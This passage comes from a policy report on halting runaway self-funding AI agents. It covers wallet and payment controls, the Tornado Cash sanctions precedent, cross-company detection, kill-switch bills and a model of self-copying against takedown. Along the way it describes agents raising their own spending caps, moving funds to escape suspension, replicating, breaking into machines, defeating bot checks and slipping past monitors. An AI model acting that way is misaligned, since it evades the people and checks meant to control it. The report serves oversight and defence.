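A wallet company has more direct control over an agent's payments than any processor, because it can refuse to make them at all. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI* describes a wallet that an agent signs in to with an emailed code. Coinbase screens every transfer against the US sanctions list and blocks prohibited ones before they reach the blockchain. It also blocks payments it judges high-risk, and the user can set limits per session and per transaction.

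Coinbase calls this a self-custody wallet, yet the keys stay in its own infrastructure and the agent never has access to them. If the agent can't sign transactions without Coinbase, Coinbase can stop it from spending, whatever the wallet is called. The label may still matter legally. In Europe, regulated crypto companies that hold customers' wallets have duties equivalent to a bank's to check identity and prevent money laundering, according to Clifford Chance, whereas someone who only supplies wallet software may have none.

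Circle offers finer controls over its agent wallets. The customer can cap USDC transfers per transaction, day, week and month, and can restrict the wallet to approved recipients or block particular ones. Circle's example sets a daily cap of $500, and the agent in the earlier budget would use less than 6% of that.

These caps are meant to protect the owner's money from mistakes and theft. They help stop an agent only if its owner is paying attention and sets them low enough. An owner who has lost interest may have set no cap, or one high enough for the agent to run indefinitely. Coinbase has kept adding controls, including some for its agent trading tool in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026), but these also give authority to the user.

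Spending caps can also fail if the agent raises them itself. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of ten leading models could raise caps their users had set, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

A wallet company's refusal to sign is more reliable, since it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. It also covers more than an issuer's freeze, because a company that controls the key can stop the agent from spending any coin at the address. An agent that expected this could first move its money to a self-custodial wallet, which costs almost nothing. Suspension works best when the agent doesn't expect it, or when the agent's owner chose a company's wallet for convenience and never thought about how to resist a suspension.

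### How much money moves over x402

A facilitator, a firm that checks and settles x402 payments for sellers, could refuse an agent's payments to many sellers at once. That would matter only if agents bought a lot through x402 and a few facilitators handled most of those payments.

Counts of the traffic depend on what analysts exclude. The adjusted total in Visa's *Agentic Payments from the Ground Up* is less than a third of Hodge's.

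| Count | Networks and period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Solana, same period | 49.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Visa, adjusted | All x402, from May 2025 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |

Hodge then tried to estimate how much of the money came from agents. After Hodge removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk transfers from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, $25.62 million remained. Under a loose test, Hodge counted a wallet as an agent's if its payments went through a facilitator, averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. A strict test also required that the pattern last for months and that the wallet either appear in a public register of agents or pay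 more than one seller.

By these tests, agents accounted for 0.6% to 7.5% of the remaining money, or roughly $154,000 to $1.9 million in about 16 months. Hodge estimates agents' 2026 spending at only $5,000 to $11,000 a month. That would support six to 13 agents like the one in the earlier budget, at $832 a month each.

The true number could well be higher. Hodge's tests classify a wallet that keeps paying the same price as an ordinary script, so an agent that rents the same server every month and buys the same kind of data would be counted as a script too. Agents can also pay through other systems. A Keyrock report written with Coinbase and Tempo describes systems from Stripe, Google and Visa, some of which handle card payments, as complements to x402 rather than competitors. Even so, these figures don't indicate that a large population of agents relies on x402.

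Traffic may also be falling. According to the Clifford Chance notes, x402 volumes had dropped materially by June 2026, which raised the question of whether rewards had inflated the early numbers. *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026), from the small tracking site x402intel, traced $32,900 on Base from 5,620 buyers to known sellers in the 30 days to October 12. That is about $6 a buyer, enough to cover about five hours of the agent's budget. The site calls its figure a floor because it excludes sellers the site couldn't identify.

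### Who settles the payments

Coinbase is the largest facilitator on Base. It screens payments and declines those that involve sanctioned or high-risk addresses, according to Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator*. Sellers connect to the service with an API key, so Coinbase can identify a seller's account and could revoke the key. The agent has no account there, so Coinbase sees only the agent's address and its payments to sellers that use the service.

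Figures from Ling and colleagues give the shares of the 30 facilitators on Base:

| Facilitator | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | 63.5% | 63.2% |
| PayAI | 17.2% | 9.9% |
| Daydreams | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Heurist | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| The other 26 | 4.8% | 20.5% |

Four companies settled 95% of the payments, but about 85% of those payments stayed within a single wallet or a linked cluster of wallets. The table therefore mostly shows which facilitator a few large operators preferred. Purchases by real agents could be spread quite differently, so they may not be as concentrated as the spam payments, which went through three banks.

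The shares also shift quickly. Coinbase led the market until mid-December 2025. By early January 2026, its rival Dexter was settling about half of each day's x402 transactions and Coinbase between a quarter and a third, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Coinbase, Dexter, PayAI and DayDreams Lead x402 Transactions With Major Market Share*. Dexter is strongest on Solana, where it was the largest facilitator over the whole period Ling and colleagues studied.

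On January 1, Coinbase began charging sellers a tenth of a cent per settlement after a free monthly allowance. Daily payments on Base fell by about 684,000, the largest lasting drop that Ling and colleagues recorded. They can't separate the effect of the fee from that of some large operators' decision to stop at around the same time. Many of the lost payments were probably operators paying themselves, which made sense only while it was free. A host charging $9.99 for a server would hardly notice the fee, so the episode is weak evidence about whether real sellers would leave a facilitator that blocked some of their customers.

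A seller can switch from Coinbase to another facilitator, or verify and settle payments itself if it is willing to deal with the blockchain directly and pay the network fees. This takes some technical work but no approval from a bank, whereas the spammers had to persuade a new bank to accept them. If Coinbase refused an agent's payments, the agent would therefore lose access only to sellers that stay with Coinbase, and only until it changed its address, so a single facilitator probably can't stop an agent.

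The number of sellers is a tighter limit. Coinbase's catalogue listed 25,163 services on Base in June 2026, but Ling and colleagues traced them to only 811 receiving addresses, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more. An agent that relied on the catalogue would have far fewer working suppliers than there are listed services, and investigators would have far fewer sellers to contact. These numbers exclude sellers outside the catalogue.

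Payments are even more concentrated in one token than in one facilitator. Hodge found that 99.6% of the money moving over x402 was in USDC, and nearly every seller in the catalogue asks for it. If Coinbase declines an agent's payment, the agent can look for a seller that uses PayAI or Dexter, but if Circle freezes the agent's address, the agent can't use that address to pay any seller in USDC, whichever facilitator the seller uses.

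## Sanctions on mixers: can law stop a program that has no operator?

A government can fine or prosecute the companies that host an agent or handle its money. Tornado Cash, a mixer on the Ethereum blockchain, has no such company at its centre and is the closest precedent for an agent that nobody runs. A mixer pools many people's deposits so that outsiders can't easily tell whose money comes out. In 2020 the developers of Tornado Cash gave up the power to change or switch off its main contracts, which kept running after the United States sanctioned them in 2022.

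### How Tornado Cash works

Tornado Cash breaks the public trail between two Ethereum addresses in four steps:

1. The user chooses a pool, which accepts deposits of one fixed size (0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether), and sends that amount with a scrambled version of a secret number.
2. The pool's contract records the scrambled number.
3. Later, the user sends the contract a zero-knowledge proof. It shows that the user knows the secret behind some deposit that is still in the pool, without revealing which one.
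4. The contract checks the proof and pays the same amount to any address the user names.

If 1,000 people have each deposited one ether, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of matching a withdrawal to its depositor. Careless users improve the observer's odds. Wang, Chaliasos and colleagues used clues such as reused addresses to rule out 27% of the possible depositors on average (*On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy*, 2022).

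Withdrawing also costs a network fee, and a new address has no ether to pay it. Sending ether from an old address would reveal the link between the two. Users can instead withdraw through a relayer, a third party who pays the fee and keeps a small part of the withdrawal.

At first, the developers could update the pools. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024) describes a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants in which at least twenty contracts became permanently unchangeable. Holders of the TORN token can still vote on other parts of the project, but not on the pools.

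Ethereum's many computers run Tornado Cash's contracts, and users pay a fee each time they call one. The pools therefore have no server that police could seize and no bills of their own. This makes Tornado Cash harder to stop than any agent described so far, since an agent has a server and bills to pay.

### Mixers with operators

Other mixers were ordinary businesses that took custody of customers' coins. One of them, ChipMixer, ran until March 2023, when German and American authorities seized its servers and about €44 million in bitcoin. The United States sanctioned another, Blender, in May 2022 for helping North Korean hackers. Sinbad opened that October, and the authorities sanctioned it and seized its website in November 2023.

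American prosecutors later charged three Russians with running both Blender and Sinbad. If the charges are true, the operators needed only about five months to replace a sanctioned mixer. But operators can go to prison, and a federal appeals court has upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the mixer Bitcoin Fog, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

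These closures may have helped Tornado Cash. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, reported in March 2024 that the North Korean hackers known as Lazarus had returned to the mixer, and suggested that Sinbad's closure was one reason.

### The sanctions and the lawsuit

The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, listed Tornado Cash on August 8, 2022. The listing covered its website, 37 contracts and a donation address. OFAC said Tornado Cash had laundered more than $7 billion since 2019, a figure that appears to include lawful deposits. Fidelity's *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash* puts the amount stolen by Lazarus at more than $455 million. Americans could no longer legally use the mixer, and Circle froze the USDC at the listed addresses.

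Six users sued, with funding from Coinbase. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the government block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. In August 2023 a federal judge in Texas ruled that the contracts were property, comparing them to a vending machine that offers a deal to whoever puts in a coin.

The Fifth Circuit appeals court reversed that decision on November 26, 2024. Judge Don Willett, writing for the court, reasoned that property can be owned and that its owner can keep other people out. Nobody can keep anyone, including the North Korean hackers the sanctions targeted, out of the pools.

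The Treasury had argued that its own rules also count contracts and services as property. Willett replied that a contract needs two parties, and a user of the pools deals only with software. He said the code is not a service either, because a service takes human effort and the code is a tool. He also rejected the comparison to a vending machine, because nobody can unplug these contracts the way an owner can unplug the machine.

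Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) reports that the Treasury chose not to appeal. It removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on March 21, 2025, citing "novel legal and policy issues", and argued that the lawsuit no longer mattered. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change the Delisting of Tornado Cash* recounts the plaintiffs' reply that OFAC couldn't escape a judgment by delisting Tornado Cash. The Texas court declared the listing unlawful in April.

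### Software without an owner

The ruling binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and Congress could change the law it interprets. Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) distinguishes contracts that an operator can update or disconnect from those that nobody can alter. The Treasury can still try to block the first kind. The judges declined to decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that the Treasury could put on its list.

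This reasoning would give an agent little protection, because its host can shut it down and its coins can be owned, even if nobody currently claims them.

The Treasury would have a different problem sanctioning a runaway agent. It would have to show that a foreign person or organization had an interest in the agent's property, and there might be no such interest. A foreign operator who collected the agent's earnings would meet the requirement, but an American who had lost control of the agent probably wouldn't.

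Civil forfeiture might work better against an agent with no owner. The US government sues the property itself, such as the coins at a particular address. It has to connect the property to a crime, but it doesn't have to find an owner first. It also needs a way to take the coins, such as a key or an issuer's cooperation.

### Prosecuting the developers

Governments couldn't stop the pools, but they could arrest the developers. Dutch authorities arrested one of them, Alexey Pertsev, two days after the sanctions. In May 2024, a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison, and he appealed.

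American prosecutors charged two other developers, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, in August 2023. Two years later a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury couldn't agree on the money-laundering and sanctions charges, so prosecutors could try him on those again. Semenov was not in custody, and he stayed on the sanctions list when the Treasury removed the contracts, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*.

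None of these cases shut down a pool. Similar prosecutions over AI agents could make people hesitate to release a program they can't later stop, and would give developers who still had some control a strong reason to use it.

### How far use fell

Three teams measured use of the mixer after the sanctions. One, Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), tracked it on Ethereum in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a New York Fed paper with a co-author at the Swiss National Bank. Another, Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), also covered copies of the mixer on the blockchains BNB Smart Chain and Polygon in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*.

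| Study | Data end | What it measured | Change after the sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | October 2022 | Daily deposits | Down 83% |
| Brownworth and colleagues | December 2023 | Weekly deposits and withdrawals | Down 72% |
| Brownworth and colleagues | December 2023 | New deposit addresses per week | Down 76% |
| Brownworth and colleagues | December 2023 | Ether held in each pool | Up in three pools, down in the 100-ether pool |
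| Cristodaro and colleagues | June 2025 | Weekly transactions on three blockchains | Down more than 90% within a month |

The two figures differ partly because they cover different periods. The 83% figure covers only the first eight weeks, when users were most alarmed, while the 72% figure is an average over more than a year.

Cristodaro and colleagues write that Ethereum averaged more than 3,800 deposits a week before the sanctions. But their table lists only 201,751 deposits on Ethereum by June 2025, a total that would take just 53 weeks to reach at that rate. The 3,800 figure probably describes a busy period rather than the average.

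A better comparison uses their table, which lists all deposits and withdrawals in the four Ethereum pools up to June 19, 2025, and an earlier one from Wang and colleagues, which lists them up to October 1, 2022. Subtracting the earlier totals from the later ones gives the activity between those dates. Subtracting withdrawals from deposits gives the amount still in each pool.

| Pool | Deposits per week, December 2019 to October 2022 | Deposits per week, October 2022 to June 2025 | Ether held, October 2022 | Ether held, June 2025 |
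|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ether | 179 | 66 | 379 | 414 |
| 1 ether | 355 | 102 | 2,684 | 2,944 |
| 10 ether | 310 | 105 | 10,100 | 15,310 |
| 100 ether | 208 | 69 | 74,800 | 129,400 |
| All four | 1,053 | 341 | 87,963 | 148,068 |

The later average of 341 deposits a week is 91% below 3,800 but only 68% below the earlier average of 1,053, so around 70% is the better estimate of the fall on Ethereum over the longer period. The true fall was slightly larger because the earlier average includes eight weeks under sanctions.

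The table also casts doubt on the statement by Cristodaro and colleagues that the pools' balances kept falling. Their own totals imply that the pools held 68% more ether in June 2025 than in October 2022. The June 2025 balance was still about a quarter below the 200,000 ether or more they report before the sanctions. A pool can grow while fewer people use it if deposits exceed withdrawals.

The recovery that Brownworth and colleagues found by the end of 2023 depended partly on which pools they counted. The three smaller pools together gained about 2,356 ether compared with their pre-sanctions averages, but the 100-ether pool lost 4,314. The pre-sanctions averages also go back to January 2020, when the mixer was new and held little, which makes a recovery easier to reach. In the later data, the 100-ether pool accounts for most of the growth.

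Cristodaro and colleagues saw no clear rebound in the mixer's use in the three months after the sanctions were removed, though that is a short time for people to regain confidence. Users still deposited about 1.14 million ether between October 2022 and June 2025, worth roughly $1.5 billion at the October 2022 price.

### Who made use fall

The pools worked as before, so the fall came from how the people and companies around them responded. On the day of the announcement, 230 addresses withdrew 48,900 ether. The main websites went offline, so people needed more technical skill to use the contracts. Some wallet apps disabled access to the mixer or displayed warnings, and some companies that pass users' requests to the blockchain refused those meant for Tornado Cash.

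Exchanges also began to block money from the mixer. Wang and colleagues found that more than 85% of the ether withdrawn after the sanctions went to an intermediary address first, probably because users hoped to avoid these blocks. Relayers had reason to worry too, since they earned a fee from each withdrawal they handled and the sanctions covered the relayer service. A user without a relayer had to pay the network fee from an address that already held ether, which could reveal the user's identity.

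Use fell almost as sharply on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, which have weaker ties to the United States. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest this happened because popular wallets apply the same compliance software on every network.

Each departure also made the mixer worse for those who stayed, because a user is easier to identify in a smaller crowd. A server rented by an agent works just as well after the host's other customers leave, so the same sanctions would probably reduce use of a hosting company less than they reduced use of the mixer.

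Some users may have moved elsewhere. Wang and colleagues saw a tiny rise in activity at another mixer, Typhoon.Network, which had been almost idle. Nobody could measure how much mixing moved to private swaps that leave no public record.

The sanctions also hurt the project's investors, as its TORN token lost about 60% of its value within days. An agent that kept its savings in its own memecoin could lose money the same way, without anyone touching its wallet.

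### The companies that assemble blocks

A Tornado Cash transaction takes effect only when someone includes it in a block, the batch of transactions that Ethereum adds to its ledger every 12 seconds. Specialist companies called builders choose transactions and assemble them into blocks. The network picks a proposer at random, who then chooses one of these blocks, usually the one that pays the most. If every builder and proposer refused Tornado Cash transactions, its pools would be useless even though their code was intact.

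Some block producers stopped processing the mixer's transactions soon after the sanctions, including Ethermine, the largest under Ethereum's older system. Yet the share of blocks containing such transactions generally rose between September 2022 and December 2023. Six users were challenging the sanctions in court, and block builders couldn't be sure the law applied to them.

The Texas judge sided with the Treasury in August 2023, and Brownworth and colleagues report that builders responsible for 89% of blocks began leaving out the mixer's transactions towards the end of that month. Using a regression to account for the upward trend in the share of blocks with such transactions, they estimate that the ruling reduced that share by about 13% overall, but by about two thirds when Titan and Faith, two builders that kept including them, are excluded.

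Titan built only about a tenth of Ethereum's blocks, but it included nearly all the transactions that other large builders refused. If one block in nine accepts a transaction, a user waits just under two minutes on average. If only one in a hundred did, the average wait would be 20 minutes. Refusals by most builders therefore delay a transaction, which fails only if every builder and every proposer who builds blocks refuses it. Still, the mixer was vulnerable because it relied on one large builder, and Titan could have started refusing its transactions too.

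Proposers reacted differently. According to Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), each large proposer kept the same policy throughout. The two biggest, which together proposed about 40% of blocks, accepted Tornado Cash transactions, while some others never did. A proposer can't see what is in a block before choosing it but usually knows who built it, so it can avoid builders that include the mixer's transactions.

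Some proposers accepted these blocks even though the blocks paid 15% to 23% less in priority fees, the extra that users offer for faster processing. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that these proposers acted on principle. The people running the ordinary computers that check finished blocks could in theory have rejected them, but made no effort to. All these figures predate the appeals court ruling and the delisting, which removed the main legal reason to refuse.

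### Privacy and free speech

The plaintiffs had lawful reasons to use the mixer. One had donated to Ukraine's war effort and feared that Russian hackers would trace the payment. Another learned that someone had linked his cryptocurrency to his home address. According to a figure Willett cites, nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 was tied to laundering, while the rest had no known tie to it.

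Sanctions on the pools affected all of these users, as well as people who had never used the pools. Anyone can send money through Tornado Cash to a stranger's address without the stranger's consent, so a person could receive sanctioned property involuntarily. People with deposits in the pools needed a government licence to withdraw their own money legally.

The plaintiffs also argued that the sanctions violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Publishing code and donating to a cause can both be forms of speech. The Treasury answered that people remained free to read and share the code, and the sanctions prohibited only transactions. The Texas judge agreed that the right to donate doesn't include a right to use any particular service. The plaintiffs didn't appeal on this point, so the Fifth Circuit never ruled on it.

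The Treasury's distinction would easily apply to agents. A government could let people publish an agent's software while forbidding companies to sell computing to a particular running copy. Closing one agent's account would also affect fewer innocent people than sanctioning a mixer, which can trap other users' savings in its pool.

### What carries over to agents

Most of the people who stopped using Tornado Cash risked fines, prosecution, or having exchanges refuse their money. These risks would not deter an agent unless it was instructed to obey sanctions. In that respect, an agent is more like Lazarus, which was already under sanctions and returned to the mixer anyway.

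An agent's suppliers do have something to lose. The builders' response is the best evidence of how such companies might behave, because builders were also serving customers they didn't know. Most builders complied once a court upheld the sanctions, and they lost little by doing so. A host would also lose little by turning away one agent, and hosts might comply sooner if the law were clear from the start.

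But builders had a published list of addresses to avoid, and the pools, unlike an agent, could never move to new ones. A few suppliers might also keep serving agents on principle, as some proposers did with Tornado Cash, even if it meant losing a little revenue.

A Tornado Cash user needs a block builder to include a withdrawal only once, but an agent would need its compute suppliers to keep serving it for as long as it runs.

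## Finding an agent and acting at several points at once

A supplier can refuse an agent only if it knows which of its customers is the agent. The host, the model provider and the stablecoin issuer each have some of the information needed to identify it, but they rarely have a reason to compare records. If the agent has copied itself, somebody also has to find the copies faster than new ones appear.

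### How an agent gets noticed

According to *Personality Self-Replicators*, the first challenge is noticing such an agent, because one that harms nobody and breaks no obvious law probably won't stand out.

A harmful agent is easier to find because its victims can complain. Reports about its server and reports about its wallet usually go to different companies, but the companies' records overlap.

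| Company | What it can see | What connects it to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The server, its IP address and the payment for the rent | The IP address and the paying wallet |
| Model provider | The requests, where they come from and who pays for them | The IP address and the paying wallet |
| Stablecoin issuer | The wallet and its transfers on the public blockchain | The wallet's payments to the host and the model provider |

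If a victim reports a server to its host, the host can look up which wallet paid the rent. Anyone with that wallet's address can look it up on the blockchain and may see regular payments to a company that sells inference. That company can check which account the payments funded, or which account sends requests from the server's IP address. If it stores the requests, it can read the agent's instructions and recent steps, which may mention other servers and wallets. If those wallets hold a stablecoin, its issuer can freeze them if its policy allows.

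The model provider therefore probably knows the most about an agent that buys inference. Investigators have less information if the agent runs its own model.

An agent can be hard to trace even if it isn't hiding, because it may buy model access through a reseller or share an IP address with many other customers. A match is therefore only a lead, and a company that acts on it too quickly could cut off an innocent customer who uses the same reseller.

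### Sharing what each company knows

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, recommends that organizations share signals about incidents, so that a pattern one of them finds can help the rest. But it notes that companies have no forum for coordinating a response across platforms, and no clear legal protection if they halt a service together. A host that gave a model company its customer's payment details might also breach privacy law or its own contract.

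Proposed American reporting rules would help only partly, because the duties fall on developers, and a host or a stablecoin issuer may be the first to come across a runaway agent. A federal bill from June 2026 would require developers of the most advanced models to report accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Another bill would require large AI companies to report serious safety incidents to the federal government, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action* (2026).

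Timing matters as much as information. If the host acts on Monday, the model provider on Wednesday and the issuer on Friday, the agent can rent a new server on Tuesday and sign up with another model provider on Thursday. If all three act within the same hour, the agent loses its server, its access to the model and its money. It can then recover only if a copy with its own money survives elsewhere.

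A single company can set a deadline for such decisions. At OpenAI, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), a monitoring model alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and staff must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face. A similar rule between companies would be riskier, because each false alarm could stop a customer's business.

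### Who can order a shutdown

A company can usually suspend an agent under its own terms of service. A court order matters when the company refuses or isn't sure it may act. Hu and Fangting observe that an agent whose owner has died has no operator to subpoena. A court can still send orders to the agent's suppliers, which have names and addresses. Reid and colleagues find that in open environments nobody has standing to enforce a shutdown across every deployment, so investigators may need a separate order for each company, and sometimes for each country.

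*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully and quickly cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped control. If companies don't act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts. Officials would also have to locate the machine, and backup power might keep it running, as it did for data centres in two recent cases when they lost their grid connection. Cutting the power would make little sense for an agent on a $9.99 server, since every other customer in the building could lose service too.

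The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would require certain companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their AI. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* explains that the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The bill defines loss of control as a risky action the developer did not intend, according to Rozen's *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and failing to maintain the shutdown capability up to $2 million a day.

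The bill is poorly suited to self-funding agents. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model trained with a large amount of computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. That leaves out small hosts, and no developer can switch off an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. Shutting down a closed model to stop one agent would cut off everyone else who uses the model. A narrower order could target the agent's account, but the provider can already close that account without an order. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it dangerously unclear who would use such a switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

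Qu and colleagues discuss giving agents a limited legal identity, so that an agent could be sued, fined or required to carry insurance even if nobody owned it. But people could also use the agent to shield themselves from liability, so Qu and colleagues favour attaching obligations to the agent's money, which authorities could freeze or seize, while keeping people liable if they materially help with or profit from its deployment.

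### Copying against takedown

The survival condition that Qu and colleagues give compares how fast each agent makes copies with how fast others shut them down. If both rates stay constant, the expected number of agents after t days is:

N(t) = N(0) × e^((λ_spawn − λ_takedown) × t)

Suppose an agent runs for seven days on average before somebody shuts it down. The takedown rate is then 1/7, or about 0.143 a day.

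| | One new copy per agent every 10 days | One new copy per agent every 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Copying rate per day | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Takedown rate per day | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Net rate per day | −0.043 | +0.057 |
| Result | The population halves in about 16 days | The population doubles in about 12 days |

The halving or doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by the size of the net rate. The population holds steady when each agent makes one copy every seven days, which matches the average time to takedown. Near that point, a small change can turn a shrinking population into a growing one. If the average time to takedown rose from seven days to eleven, even the slower population would grow.

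These are averages, and luck matters when there are few agents. If copying and takedown happen at random times, a single agent that copies itself every five days on average still has a 71% chance of eventually being wiped out along with all its descendants (the daily takedown rate of 0.143 divided by the daily copying rate of 0.2), partly because somebody may shut it down before it makes its first copy. With ten such agents, the chance that all of them and their descendants are wiped out is only about 3%.

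This is a strong reason to act early. Another, given in *Personality Self-Replicators*, is that surviving copies pass on whatever changes helped them survive. The takedown rate could then fall over time even if investigators worked just as hard.

Money also limits how often an agent can copy itself. In the earlier budget, a second server and a week of operation on it cost about $202. To save that much every seven days, an agent would need to earn about $57 a day, twice what the blog-writing agent made. It could give each copy less money, but the copy would then have less time to start earning. An agent that broke into machines, as agents did in Palisade Research's tests, would avoid this cost.

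In the model, a freeze can also do more than a host takedown. Suppose ten copies share one wallet, and each makes a new copy every five days. If a host removes one extra copy, the other nine grow back to ten in under two days. Freezing the shared wallet affects all ten at once. If they could then afford to copy only every ten days, the population would start to shrink. If they couldn't afford to copy at all, ordinary takedowns would halve their number in about five days, and any that ran out of inference would stop sooner.

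A freeze loses this advantage if each copy has its own wallet. Even a group whose funds are frozen can recover if its members earn new money before somebody shuts them down.

### Finding every copy

A coordinated takedown can fail if investigators miss one copy of the agent. Suppose there are ten copies, and investigators have a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. Their chance of finding all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. To have a 90% chance of finding all ten, they would need about a 99% chance of finding each one.

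Searches for copies of the same agent are unlikely to be independent. The copies may share a wallet, an API account or distinctive wording in their instructions, so that a clue to one leads to the others. In the extreme case, investigators find all ten copies 90% of the time and none of them 10% of the time. They still find nine on average, but their chance of a complete takedown is 90%, compared with 35% if the searches were independent. They also have a 10% chance of missing every copy, which would be almost impossible with independent searches.

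Searching again helps if the first search missed copies by chance. With two independent searches, each copy would have a 1% chance of escaping both, and investigators would find all ten about 90% of the time. A second search helps much less if the miss had a lasting cause, such as a host that won't share its records.

Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring show that repeated searches can miss the same things. Axios reports that across ten trials, the monitors missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks every time and caught only eight every time. Those eight alone put the average detection rate at 20% or more. If each trial had an independent 20% chance of catching each attack, only about four attacks would have escaped all ten trials. The tests involved sabotage by a model inside the company rather than copies scattered across hosts, but investigators looking for copies could have similar blind spots.

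Waiting to find more copies also gives the agent time to make new ones. If investigators leave ten copies running for a week, and each copies itself every five days, there will be about 26 by the end. Waiting makes sense only if it improves the search enough to make up for that growth.

### Watching servers while sparing ordinary customers

*Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that hosts prepare to detect servers that call model providers frequently, and then check those servers for dangerous behaviour. A host can often see which services a server contacts even when encryption hides the contents. But this method would also pick out customer-service bots, coding tools and many ordinary businesses, which make the same calls, and it would miss an agent that runs its own model on the server.

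Suppose a host has 5,000 servers that call models constantly, and five of them belong to runaway agents. A detector that flags 90% of the agents and 2% of the other servers would flag four or five agents and about 100 ordinary customers. If the host suspended every flagged server, about 96% of the suspensions would be mistakes.

Combining records from several companies would help distinguish agents from ordinary customers. Suppose a second clue, such as a link to a wallet that victims have reported, appeared for 80% of the flagged agents and 1% of the flagged ordinary customers. About four agents and one ordinary customer would then have both clues. The real improvement would probably be smaller, since the two clues may be related. For example, a business that uses agents is also more likely to pay in stablecoin.

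The host could spare more customers by asking who is responsible for a server before suspending it. It might allow a few days for an answer, unless the server was attacking somebody. An abandoned agent might have nobody to answer for it, though a capable agent could try to answer for itself. Qu and colleagues suggest tests that tell people from programs, but Reid and colleagues warn that agents increasingly defeat these tests.

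Qu and colleagues also suggest adding economic friction for fully automated customers. For instance, a host could take a $100 deposit from new customers and return it after three months of good behaviour. An ordinary customer would lose almost nothing. The deposit would raise the cost of each new copy from $202 to $302, but only at hosts that charged it. An agent that could afford a copy every five days without the deposit could then afford one every seven and a half days, which is just slow enough for the population to shrink in the example above.

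### Identity schemes for agents

Ordinary agents would be easier to spare from a cutoff if they could show who was responsible for them. ERC-8004, a standard on the Ethereum blockchain, lets an agent register an identity that links to an "agent card", a file describing what the agent does. Separate registries hold other users' ratings of the agent and the results of outside checks.

Recording a claim on a blockchain doesn't make it true. Allen and colleagues note that reputation systems tend to favour established agents, and that an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, objects that ERC-8004 identifies an agent's card rather than the computation behind it. The program could therefore change while its registered identity stayed the same.

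Suzuki built an agent that closes this gap. A fixed calculation turns the agent's private key into its neural network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each time the agent updates its state, it must prove that it still uses those weights, or the blockchain rejects the update. The agent ran for 2.36 days on a test network. It had only 416 weights, whereas useful language models have billions, so the method is far from practical for the agents discussed here. The method would also prove only that the same agent was still running, not that any person was responsible for it.

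Reid and colleagues find that the technical standards for agent credentials are mature, but that no widely trusted organization issues the credentials. Without a central issuer, no one can reliably announce that a credential has been withdrawn. They cite research on Moltbook, a social network for agents, that identified only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. If one person can register many agents, those agents can give each other good ratings.

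Registration is voluntary, so a runaway agent can stay unregistered. The scheme would restrict such an agent only if suppliers refused unregistered agents, which would also exclude harmless customers who had never heard of ERC-8004. Under a milder policy, suppliers would give registered agents with a known owner the benefit of the doubt and ask the rest more questions.

Requiring every agent to have an owner has limits too. Hu and Fangting wrote a fictional standard, dated 2035, under which each agent on a blockchain must have a human owner and a human heir. They had language models play both its designers and its attackers. In the last round, an agent invented a human owner on paper and inherited itself. This is speculation rather than evidence of what agents can do, but the weakness is real, because a valid registration doesn't guarantee that anyone can stop the agent.

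### Built-in halts and circuit breakers

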